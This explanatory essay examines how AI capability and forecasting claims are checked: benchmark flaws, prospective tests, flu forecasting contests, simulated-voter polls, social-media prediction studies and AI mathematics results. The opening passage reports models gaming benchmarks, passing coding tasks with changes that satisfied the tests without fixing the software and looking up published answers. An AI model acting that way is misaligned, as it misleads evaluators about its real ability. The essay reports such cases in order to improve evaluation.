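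These audits show how an agent could cheat. CAISI searched the records of its own past tests to find out what ordinary models had done. It found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most benchmarks, though attempts were much more common. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks with changes that satisfied the tests but would not have properly fixed the software, adding about one percentage point to its score. CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. More capable models may find more loopholes. On Cybench, which tests computer security skills, CAISI found only two models that succeeded by looking up published solutions, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and they were among the more recent and capable models tested.

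### Right answers marked wrong

Faults in a benchmark can also make models look worse than they are. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for faulty questions by comparing many models' answers. If a benchmark measures one ability, models that do well overall should do better on each question, so a question that strong models tend to get wrong and weak models tend to get right is suspicious. The Stanford-led group used this to pick 50 questions from each of nine benchmarks, and reviewers, including doctors and a native Thai speaker, checked them.

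On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the questions it selected had real flaws. In a set of Thai exams, software that read the questions from images misread a seven as a three, which removed the right answer from the options. A safety benchmark tested whether models would produce an offensive stereotype by prompting them for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", slang for a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds got better scores.

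The school mathematics benchmark GSM8K had a simpler problem. Its grading program accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". Truong and colleagues reviewed the first 100 questions and judged about 30 invalid, nearly all because of the grading program. Only about two had an ambiguous question or a wrong official answer. Their paper's introduction gives a figure of about 5% for how much of GSM8K is faulty, which is lower because it is based on earlier work that did not include grading problems.

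DeepSeek-R1 rose from the third-lowest score to the second-highest among the models compared after the benchmark was corrected. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and its grader wrongly rejects answers that include cents on 50 of them. A model that solves 97% of all the questions but always includes cents scores about 92%. A weaker model that solves 94% and leaves out the cents scores 94%. When most models score above 90%, a few dozen faulty questions can reverse the ranking.

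The method needs results from many different models, ideally 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations, and it can flag a good question that tests a different skill from the rest. Stanford HAI's publicity piece, *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), overstated the finding by reporting that 5% of thousands of benchmarks could have serious flaws. The paper studied nine benchmarks, and its 5% refers to questions in GSM8K.

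### Two coding benchmarks that OpenAI gave up

OpenAI had a second reason besides contamination to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models' limitations caused the remaining failures. It selected 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one.

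OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks, or about 82, had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable model or person. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the task had not specified. For example, one task's tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described, as in a task that described one bug but had tests covering three.

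The 59.4% applies only to tasks that OpenAI chose because a model had trouble with them. But the 82 faulty tasks are still 16.4% of all 500. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, barely above the best score at the time. It could score higher only by guessing or remembering what the hidden tests require. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

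OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, made by Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety also switched its public dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

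OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and software engineers judged 249 broken. Some of the broken tasks had the same faults as before, and others had tests so weak that incomplete work could pass.

These figures make the 80.3% hard to interpret. If no model could pass any of the 249 tasks, the highest possible score would be 66%. The engineers thought weak tests were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and passing all of those tasks would raise the limit to about 75%. The best models scored higher than that, so they must have passed some tasks with other faults. They may have guessed well or had help. According to The Decoder, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark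 because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The published figures don't show whether the score overstates or understates programming ability.

An AI company has an interest in blaming the test when its models fail, but OpenAI's second audit also cast doubt on high scores, including those of OpenAI's own models.

### Models that change or disappear

Many of the strongest models run only on their developers' computers. When a developer retires one, outsiders can no longer run it, and its published scores become as hard to check as an old Twitter study. A developer can also update a model without changing its name, so that people trying to repeat a test unknowingly test a different system.

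Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 70% on a test in March, and a critic gets 62% in October. The first score may have been too high, the model may have changed, or the critic may have set up the test differently. If the developer did not record which version it tested, or no longer offers that version, there may be no way to tell which explanation is right. Models that anyone can download avoid this problem, as long as somebody keeps a copy.

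The test can also change. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, included tasks on live websites. When Zhu and colleagues examined it, changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its web browser section, lowering one agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points. An older agent tested before the changes would have looked better by comparison. Zhu and colleagues recommend giving agents a frozen copy of everything they need.

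### How to check

The most direct check is to read transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a test. They can show that a model passed a task without earning it, or that the grader rejected a right answer. If 5% of the passes are undeserved, a random sample of 60 passes has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 1% are, the chance is 45%, and the reader would need about 300 transcripts to raise it to 95%. CAISI therefore uses several AI models to search all the transcripts and has people check what they flag. The models searched better when they had the intended solution and examples of what counts as cheating.

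A second grader should mark a sample without seeing the first grader's decisions. The second grader can be a person or a different program, but it should not share the first one's rules, or it will reject "$7.00" too. Disagreements are useful even when nobody can say who is right, because they often point to an unclear task. OpenAI's two reviews differed by 49 tasks, which suggests that counts of broken tasks are imprecise.

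A tester can separate progress in models from changes in the test by rerunning an old model alongside the new one. Suppose the old model scored 60% in January and the new one scores 72% in June. If the old model now scores 67%, only 5 of the 12 points come from the new model, and the other 7 come from changes in the test or the software around it. Such changes are common. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page notes a significant upgrade to its testing software in February 2026, so scores from before and after that date are not directly comparable.

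A published score should come with the date, the exact versions of the model, benchmark and testing software, and the tools the model could use. These details are easy to miss. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other testers had not, and it noticed the difference only because the others had published their transcripts. The benchmark's instructions gave no clear rule on internet access.

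## Test on outcomes nobody knew yet

Most of the faults described so far arise because the answer is already available to a person or a model. A prospective test, in which people record their predictions before anyone knows the outcome, removes several of these faults. Researchers can't choose the parties or dates that best fit an election that hasn't happened. The result can't be in a model's training data or turn up in a web search. The election studies lacked this protection, since none of the papers Gayo-Avello surveyed had predicted a future election.

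A prospective test can still have too few cases, and it can mislead if people report only their successes. If 32 people each toss a coin to predict the winners of five two-way elections, on average one of them will get all five right. That person may seem skilled to anyone who doesn't hear about the other 31. The world can also change after the test. Google Flu Trends did well on live estimates in the 2007–08 season but missed the swine flu pandemic in spring 2009.

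### How to run one

The analyst who used searches for "itchy eyes" to estimate hay fever cases could have run a prospective test with almost no extra work.

1. *Fix the method.* Write down the rule, or for an AI system the exact model version, instructions and tools. If a person will correct forecasts that look odd, that is part of the method too.
2. *Record each prediction with a date.* A public web page will do, or an email to an outsider. Someone who wants to keep the predictions private for a while can publish a hash, a short code calculated from the file that will no longer match if anyone edits it.
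3. *Name the scoring rule, the baseline and the end date.* Here that could be mean absolute error over the next 20 weeks, compared with repeating the clinic's latest figure. Without an end date, the analyst could stop while ahead. The Flu MetroCast Hub, a contest for city-level flu forecasts in 2025–26, promised a pre-registered evaluation, in which the organisers commit to a plan before they see the results.
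4. *Publish every result.* This includes the weeks when the method broke down and any other versions that were running at the same time.

### Scoring a probability

Many forecasts are probabilities, which are harder to mark right or wrong. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

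On 2 November 2024, three days before the US presidential election, two forecasters gave Kamala Harris almost the same chance of winning. Aaru, a company that simulates voters with language models, put it at 50.5%, and Nate Silver's newsletter Silver Bulletin put it at 48.2%, according to the newsletter's article *AI polls are fake polls* (2026). Harris lost, so the scores are:

Aaru: (0.505 − 0)² = 0.255

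Silver Bulletin: (0.482 − 0)² = 0.232

Aaru favoured the loser and Silver Bulletin favoured the winner, but their scores differ by only 0.023 because both gave the candidates nearly even odds. One election can't show which forecaster is better.

The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70% will score 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on average. One who says 100% will score a perfect 0 if the event happens and 1 if it does not, for a worse average of 0.30.

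Scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, though. If the events in a set happen 5% of the time, a forecaster who says 5% every time will score about 0.05 without knowing anything about any particular event. Excellent forecasters could score far worse on close elections.

### The flu contests

In the early 2010s there were many flu forecasting models, but most researchers published their results months or years after the season. Researchers also predicted different things and measured accuracy differently. According to the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, the CDC responded by starting a forecasting contest in the 2013–14 season, the season after Google Flu Trends' largest overestimates. The contest, now called FluSight, has run every season since, except 2020–21.

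Under the rules in the CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026*, teams submit forecasts by 11 p.m. Eastern time each Wednesday from November to May. They predict how many people hospitals will admit with confirmed flu in the current week and in each of the next three, for the country and for every state. Each forecast gives probabilities for different totals, such as a 10% chance of fewer than 100 admissions and a 90% chance of fewer than 200. The files are public, so nobody can quietly change a forecast later.

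The main scoring rule is the weighted interval score, which favors narrow ranges that contain the outcome. Lower scores are better. The score for each range is its width, plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. The penalty is the size of the miss multiplied by 2 and divided by the stated chance of a miss, so for an 80% range it is ten times the miss. Suppose a confident team gives an 80% chance that a state will have between 100 and 200 admissions, and a cautious team gives an 80% chance of between 50 and 300. If there are 150 admissions, the confident team scores 100 and the cautious team 250. If there are 230, the confident team has missed by 30, so its score rises to 400, while the cautious team's stays at 250. The full score is a weighted average of the scores for several ranges and the error of the team's middle estimate.

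The contest's baseline predicts that the latest weekly number will repeat, with a range based on past week-to-week changes. This is close to the one-data-point rule that was more accurate than Google Flu Trends, and it is still hard to beat. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, compared the eligible models with it. Only 5 of the teams' 21 models did better in 2021–22, and 11 of 16 did in 2022–23. (The paper's own totals, 6 of 23 and 12 of 18, include the baseline itself and the CDC's combined forecast.)

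That combined forecast, or ensemble, is the median of the teams' numbers. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives its results for states and territories over three seasons.

| Season | Score, ensemble | Score, baseline | Outcomes inside the 95% range, ensemble | Outcomes inside the 95% range, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
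| 2022–23 | 62 | 85 | 81% | 68% |
| 2023–24 | 43 | 57 | 92% | 86% |
| 2024–25 | 75 | 125 | 91% | 78% |

The ensemble scored 25% to 40% better than the baseline each season. Its 95% ranges were too narrow every season, containing the outcome less than 95% of the time, but the baseline's were worse.

It is less clear whether combining forecasts beats the best single model. Dudley and Eisenberg (2025) point out that the CDC's COVID-19 ensemble was only 1% better than the best single model, and that its flu ensembles have often ranked below individual models. Mathis and colleagues ranked the flu ensemble second in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23. But a health department has to choose a forecast before the season, without knowing which model will do best. A model from Northeastern University ranked first in 2022–23, with an error 39% lower than the baseline's, but had been 2% worse than the baseline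 the season before. Only one model, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat the ensemble in both seasons.

*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten seasons and found that the ensemble was among the top forecasts every year, while no single type of model was consistently best. Teams that had taken part for more years also tended to be more accurate, perhaps because they learned from failed live forecasts or because weaker teams dropped out.

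Giving more weight to teams with good records can improve a combined forecast, but a weighting that worked in past seasons may not work in the next. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza* describes a weighted combination of 21 models that did well enough in a live season for the CDC to adopt it for 2018–19. The current ensemble has gone back to equal weights. Frutos and colleagues tried six weighted versions on the three later seasons. At least one beat the plain median every season, but a different version was best at the national level each time. One version, which used the teams' scores from the previous six weeks, beat the plain median in the first two seasons, but adopting it then would have made the third season's forecasts slightly worse.

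All these forecasts are least reliable when flu changes fast. In one week of November 2022, as admissions rose sharply, the ensemble's 95% ranges for one week ahead contained the true number in only 29% of places. The CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026), which combined 37 forecasts from 29 groups, predicted between 4,100 and 24,000 admissions nationally in the last week of February. That range may reflect the real uncertainty, but it is too wide to help a hospital planner much.

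### Google's second attempt at flu

One of the 29 groups was Google, which in 2025 had introduced ERA, a system that writes scientific software. ERA needs a task with a numerical score, as Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) explain in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*. A language model writes a program, the system runs and scores it, and the model then tries to improve it. A search procedure chooses which earlier version to build on, so ERA can go back when a series of changes stops helping. It can work through hundreds of versions.

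The researchers tested ERA on forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions for the 2024–25 season. Its average error, measured by weighted interval score, was 26, about 10% lower than the 29 for the ensemble from the CDC-coordinated forecast hub.

A system that tries hundreds of programs and keeps the highest scorer can easily pick one that scored well by chance. Aygün and colleagues guarded against this by choosing each program on six weeks of data and scoring it on the weeks that followed. But they ran the test after most of the season was over, using the data available on 1 May 2025. ERA may therefore have used corrected figures that the hub's teams lacked when they made their forecasts, and the researchers could see how the season had gone when they designed the study.

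Google then entered the live contests, submitting flu forecasts every week from November 2025 and joining the COVID-19 hub late that year. In April 2026, Google Research (2026) reported that Google was at or near the top of both public leaderboards. Nicholas Reich, the professor who ran the leaderboards, was a consultant on Google's project, so this was not fully independent evidence, but anyone could check the scores against the public forecasts. The CDC published its *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) on 30 September. The same day, *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* (Shamsi, 2026) reported that the CDC had found Google's model the best at forecasting flu admissions.

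This is much better evidence than the 26 to 29, and better than Google ever had for Flu Trends. Google sent in its forecasts before the admissions happened, under rules it had not written, and an outside agency scored them. But it covers only one season, and the winner among some 30 teams has usually had some luck as well as skill. Northeastern's model shows how much a ranking can change from year to year.

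### AI systems that forecast the news

General forecasting by language models has also moved from tests on past data to live tests. In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety announced a forecasting program built on GPT-4o and called it superhuman. It had tested the program on questions that were already settled, using a web search meant to return only older articles. Critics objected that the search could have let in later information, and that the program did worse than human forecasters on newer questions. Even without a leak, matching a crowd of good forecasters on one set of questions would be limited evidence that the program was superhuman.

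*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses only questions about future events, which nobody could answer yet. The benchmark automatically generates 1,000 questions and regularly replaces them. Experts, members of the public and language models all answered the same 200 questions, and the experts did better than the best model.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments between AI programs and professional forecasters. Its report on the first quarter of 2025, cited in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), is titled "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots". Both results come from models used in 2024 and early 2025, which their developers have since replaced several times, so the results don't show how well the best systems of late 2026 can forecast.

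Readers of a newer result should check the number of questions. Suppose a model and a group of experts answer the same 200 questions, and the gap between their squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions. The standard error of the average gap is 0.2 / √200, or about 0.014, so a difference in Brier score of less than about 0.03 could be luck. The uncertainty is larger if many questions depend on the same event, such as a fall in share prices.

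The subject of the questions matters too. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, criticizes the live benchmarks for including questions of little practical interest, such as the ratings of professional chess players and the rankings of podcasts. A benchmark needs many questions that settle quickly, and questions like these are easy to produce automatically. But a model could do well on them by predicting that chess ratings will change slowly, and its score would be weak evidence of how well it predicts wars or elections.

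### Why a month of trading proves little

Markets also provide a live test, because tomorrow's prices cannot leak into it. But returns vary so much that a strategy's profit may be luck. To be reasonably sure it is not, an investor needs the strategy's yearly Sharpe ratio, multiplied by the square root of the number of years, to be about 2.

| Length of the trial | Sharpe ratio needed |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 6.9 |
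| 6 months | 2.8 |
| 1 year | 2.0 |
| 4 years | 1.0 |

Investors already distrust ratios above 3, so one profitable month of trading by a language model is almost no evidence that it trades well. The fund based on Twitter mood beat the market in its first month but closed within a year.

If a model makes 500 trades in a month but nearly all of them are bets that the same few shares will rise, its result depends mostly on whether those shares rise, so the trades are weaker evidence of skill than 500 independent bets would be. When a trial enters several models, one of them will probably make money even if none has any skill. A useful report would therefore give the trial's length, the number of trades, the results of every model that entered, and what an investor would have earned by buying the same assets at the start and holding them.

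### Simulated voters in November 2026

Some people now hope to replace opinion polls with language models, as others once hoped to do by counting tweets. A researcher describes a person to the model, for example a college-educated woman in Utah who earns $70,000 a year, and asks how she would vote. Repeating this with thousands of descriptions produces something that looks like a poll. In 2024, the co-founder of Aaru, a company that runs such simulations, predicted that traditional polls would be gone by the next general election. The day before that year's election, Aaru's simulations had Harris ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and she lost all four. According to *AI polls are fake polls*, the company has since taken down its forecast page, which makes its record harder to check.

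The most careful test of the idea came in the Senate elections of November 2026. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes how the polling company created 1,000 simulated voters in each of 14 states and had OpenAI's GPT-6-sol estimate how each would vote. Verasight froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day. The typical error below is the root-mean-square error.

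| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the winning margin (percentage points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans (percentage points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Winners named correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The simulated voters did slightly worse on all three measures. A difference of one correctly predicted winner in 14 is too small to be meaningful, and errors in different states are related, so the comparison is weaker than 14 independent tests. Verasight also sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the outcome. It used preliminary vote counts and tested its own system, which may not be the best available. Still, the forecasts were on record before the vote, which makes this stronger evidence than earlier studies in which models reproduced election results that could have been in their training data.

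The simulation also depended partly on polling, because Verasight adjusted its simulated population to match a 2026 survey of party identification as well as the 2024 election results.

The simulated voters were least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. Their opinions are the hardest to guess from past behaviour, so these are the groups for which a campaign most needs a real poll. The company had found a related fault in June. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, reported an average error of 6.6 points for the whole population but 13.8 for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, because the model's estimates for every group were too close to an even split. Errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out in the total. Supporters of the tweet counts had hoped the errors in their data would cancel out in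 the same way.

Another group's simulation leaned Democratic. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave their simulated voters life stories, memories of major events and, in some cases, recent news. The simulation gave Democrats an 18.7-point lead in the House elections, when polls showed 8.7. The researchers compared this lead with polls, not votes, and say the comparison does not settle how accurate the method is. But if one simulation is too Republican and another apparently too Democratic, users can't correct the bias by always adding a few points to the same party.

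A less formal test shows how hard it can be to tell what an AI forecast adds. In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) asked ten chatbots two weeks before the vote which party would win each chamber. With access to polls and betting markets, all ten predicted that the Democrats would win both the House and the Senate. Without that information, six predicted that the Republicans would keep the Senate. The Democrats won both chambers. The ten correct answers amount to little more than one, because the chatbots had used the same few sources. A person could have got the answer from those sources without a chatbot.

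### When waiting takes too long

Prospective tests are slow. Google submitted its first flu forecasts in November 2025, and the CDC's ranking came out more than ten months later. AI developers often replace a model sooner than that, so the result may describe a system that hardly anyone still uses. Long-range forecasts take even longer to test, and one about 2030 can't be scored in time to help someone choose a model in 2026.

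Testers can save time by choosing outcomes that arrive quickly. Weather forecasters learn within days whether they were right, and a single hurricane season was enough to rank 11 models in 2025, with Google DeepMind's first, according to Semafor's *Google weather AI's 'gobsmacking' hurricane forecasts* (2025). Testers can also keep the old model running for a few weeks on the same questions as the new one. Comparing the old model's results in those weeks with its longer record gives some idea of how hard the questions were.

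*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) uses a simulated world instead of the real one, so outcomes are available as soon as the simulation has run. This removes the wait and most of the risk of leaked answers. But it also raises a problem of construct validity, because a model that understands the rules of a simulation may not understand real institutions such as a parliament.

Most capability claims aren't about forecasting, so testers can check them without waiting for events. The answers only need to be kept from the model and its developer. Outsiders can do this by writing new questions after the model's training has ended, or by keeping a set of questions private. A newly written test is the closest equivalent to an election that hasn't happened yet, but each question works only once. When testers run a model through its developer's service, the questions pass through the developer's computers,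 and the testers then have to rely on the developer's promise not to train on them.

Readers also have to trust whoever keeps the questions for a private test. The testers can earn some of that trust by publishing a few sample questions and a hash of the full set before the test, and releasing the rest when they retire the test. They should fix the model version and the scoring in advance, say who paid them, and keep the right to publish a bad result. If the developer sees the score first and decides whether anyone else does, it can hide a bad score, as it could with a private trial on a public leaderboard.

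## Set the failures beside the claims that held up

Google Flu Trends, the German tweet count and the Twitter mood study are famous partly because they went wrong. Judging all predictions from social media and search data by these three would be as selective as reporting only the successes. The same is true of judging AI by its most embarrassing announcements.

### How typical the famous failures were

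The systematic review *Using Social Media to Predict the Future* screened 958 abstracts in late 2016 and kept 106 studies that used social media to estimate or forecast something in the real world. It found positive results in every area, but some areas did far better than others. Election predictions were less accurate than polls. Results for share prices were mixed, with little evidence that social media predicted them better than other easily available data. Earthquake detection worked well because people tweet about the shaking at once, sometimes moments before standard instruments register it.

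Part of the difference is how much the people posting know. One study used tweets to predict who would win matches at the 2014 football World Cup, which fans can't know in advance, and did no better than chance in the early rounds. Another predicted when football matches would take place, which fans do know, and was right to within eight hours as much as six days ahead.

Some of the successes came from live forecasts. The EMBERS system had been forecasting protests and riots in Latin America since November 2012, using tweets, news, weather reports and other public data. It predicted 82% of the events that happened. Its warnings came almost nine days ahead on average, and 69% of them were right. Tweets were only one of its sources, so these figures don't measure how well tweets alone would have done.

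Where studies did include a good baseline, social media often added little to it.

| Prediction | Baseline | Baseline plus social media |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer confidence next month (correlation) | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Winners in New Zealand's 2011 election | 88.1% | 90.5% |
| Crime in Chicago (AUC) | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The baseline for consumer confidence used its past values, and the baseline for the New Zealand election used facts such as whether the candidate already held the seat. The Chicago study added weather data along with the tweets, so even its gain of 0.01 may not come from social media. Flu forecasts were an exception, because adding Twitter data to official figures cut their errors by 17% to 30%.

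The reviewers acknowledged that their 106 studies are too favourable a sample, because researchers tend not to publish failures. They also had to accept most of the reported scores as given. In 2017 they described the mood-based stock market studies as largely valuable, the same year that Lachanski and Pav found no effect in a longer series of tweets. One of the reviewed papers showed how misleading a good score could be by repeating three Twitter flu studies with irrelevant or invented data and getting results that were as good or better.

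The reviewers also warned that excellent results on past events were unlikely to carry over to live forecasting. In many studies of past events, the models only had to choose between a few answers, sometimes just two, such as protest or no protest, while EMBERS also had to predict where a protest would happen, what kind it would be and who would take part.

### Tweets and heart disease

One of the best-known health studies was criticized in detail and partly held up. In *Psychological Language on Twitter Predicts County-Level Heart Disease Mortality* (2015), Eichstaedt, Schwartz and colleagues matched 148 million tweets from 2009 and 2010 to 1,347 US counties. They measured how often people in each county used particular words, phrases and topics, and trained a model to predict the county's death rate from atherosclerotic heart disease, in which fatty deposits narrow the arteries. They tested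 the model on counties left out of the training.

The model's predictions correlated at 0.42 with the actual death rates, compared with 0.36 for a model using ten standard factors, including income, smoking, diabetes and obesity. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). Death rates were higher in counties where people used more angry words (a correlation of 0.17) and lower where they used more words about being absorbed in what they were doing (−0.16), but both correlations were weak.

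*Are tweets a goldmine for psychologists or just a lot of noise?* (Brock, 2018) quotes a Telegraph headline, "Angry Tweeting could increase your risk of heart disease". The study behind the headline compared counties and made no such claim. It also pointed out that the people tweeting were not the ones who were dying.

In 2018 Nick Brown and James Coyne of the University of Groningen published a draft critique titled "No Evidence That Twitter Language Reliably Predicts Heart Disease". They argued that the Twitter data and the death records were both unreliable, because Twitter users are not typical of their counties and doctors seldom confirm a cause of death with an autopsy. The share of deaths attributed to the disease ranged from 1.55% to 26.11% across counties, which one of the journal's reviewers found implausible.

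They also questioned the decision by Eichstaedt and colleagues to remove "love" from their list of words about good relationships but keep "hate" in their analysis. The same reviewer thought the researchers had probably decided this after seeing the results.

Finally, Brown and Coyne applied the word lists to suicide. They reasoned that if tweets reveal a county's psychological health, the link with suicide should be at least as strong as the link with heart disease. Instead, counties with more suicides tended to have fewer angry tweets and more tweets about love and nature.

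Eichstaedt's group replied that suicide rates are higher in rural counties and at high altitude. When they accounted for both, the correlations with suicide disappeared, while those with heart disease remained. The tweets were also related, in the expected direction, to the number of days of poor mental health that people reported in a survey. The group also tested a larger, more recent set of tweets, which again predicted heart disease better than demographic measures did.

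PeerJ's *Review History* shows that the editor partly sided with the original study. The editor considered the evidence for heart disease stronger than the evidence for suicide, and made Brown and Coyne change their title and main conclusion before accepting the paper. By then they had run the original prediction model themselves, and Eichstaedt objected in *Response to Rebuttal Letter* that they could hardly claim "no evidence" for a result they had just reproduced.

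Eichstaedt's main answer to the complaints about unreliable data, also published in PeerJ, was that random errors make it harder to predict counties the model has not seen, so they cannot explain its success. This is right about random errors, but not about errors that follow a regional pattern. The researchers split the counties at random, so the model could be trained on some counties and tested on their neighbours. If doctors in one region record heart disease more often and people there also use particular words, the model can pass the test by recognising the region. Brown and Coyne found that the correlations were stronger in the northern half of the country and mostly disappeared in the southern half, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

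A separate team, Schneuwly, Grubenmann and colleagues (2019), confirmed part of the result in *Correlating Twitter Language with Community-Level Health Outcomes*. They rebuilt a version of the method with tweets and death rates from 2014 and 2015. It reached a correlation of 0.31 in 803 counties, and their own method reached 0.46. They did not test the ten standard factors on the same data, so their results support the claim that tweets contain information about heart disease, but not that they contain more than the usual statistics. Their model also predicted diabetes well (0.73), partly by recognising features of African American English. The disease is more common in the south-east, where many African Americans live, so some of the model's success came from detecting who lived in a county rather than how people felt.

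Brown told Brock that it didn't matter whether tweets beat the standard factors, because the best predictor of a county's future heart disease rate is its current rate. Eichstaedt called this "trivially true" and said that the aim was to learn about the causes of disease. That is a fair defence of the research, but learning about causes takes more than a high correlation. When asked whether the tweets reflected heart disease in particular or something common to most diseases, Eichstaedt said that this was still unsettled. Tweets predict heart disease rates to some extent, but nobody has shown that a community's anger is the reason.

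### Ten "unsolved" problems that somebody had solved

In October 2025 an OpenAI announcement was discredited within days, but similar claims soon came true. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website listing hundreds of problems left by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. Mark Sellke of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5, then the company's newest model, had dealt with ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, restated this as "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

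Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and the website listed the problems as open only because Bloom did not know of the papers. Weil deleted the post. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers had repeated the claim. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, quoted one of them as later explaining that he had been excited about searching the literature, not about new results.

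Weil's sentence depended on two ambiguous words. "Found" can mean "discovered" or "looked up", and "unsolved" meant only that one website listed no solution. Anyone could have asked Bloom before posting. But Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, understated the model's work by saying it had scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them. Finding these papers was useful because the person who knew the list best had missed them.

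In the following months AI tools helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, by a count that the mathematician Terence Tao started. Most of this was again literature search, but some of the proofs were new. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from Harmonic, solved problem 728, which asks when one product of factorials divides another, and a computer checked the proof. Tao noted that earlier papers had proved similar results by similar methods, so the advance was modest, but it was the kind of result that Weil had wrongly announced three months earlier.

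A count of solved problems is still a poor measure of ability. The problems range from minor puzzles to some of the hardest questions in mathematics, and AI users naturally report the attempts that worked. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes the list as an informal benchmark and introduces a more rigorous one based on it. Bloom's site then had 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved. A fixed set of open problems and a record of every attempt would let readers see the failures as well as the successes.

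### AI claims that survived checking

The clearest confirmation also comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes further checks that also confirmed a 76,000-line version.

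Most of the statistical checks don't apply to a claim like this. One proof is enough, however many attempts failed before it, and nobody could have leaked an answer that did not exist. Checkers do have to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the one mathematicians care about, which is a question of construct validity. Although the proof is certain, they can't measure how much of the work Claude did. For that, readers have only the account of Alpöge, who says that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

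Medical claims need statistical evidence, and a Swedish trial is a good example of it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) covers about 106,000 women who were randomly assigned to have their breast scans read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the number of scans radiologists had to read by 44%.

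Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, so finding more is not necessarily better. The researchers therefore also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, which are more likely to be fast-growing or to have been missed at screening. These were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could have been chance. The trial confirms that radiologists with AI detect more cancers while doing less reading, but not that fewer women develop dangerous ones. It also did not test AI without radiologists.

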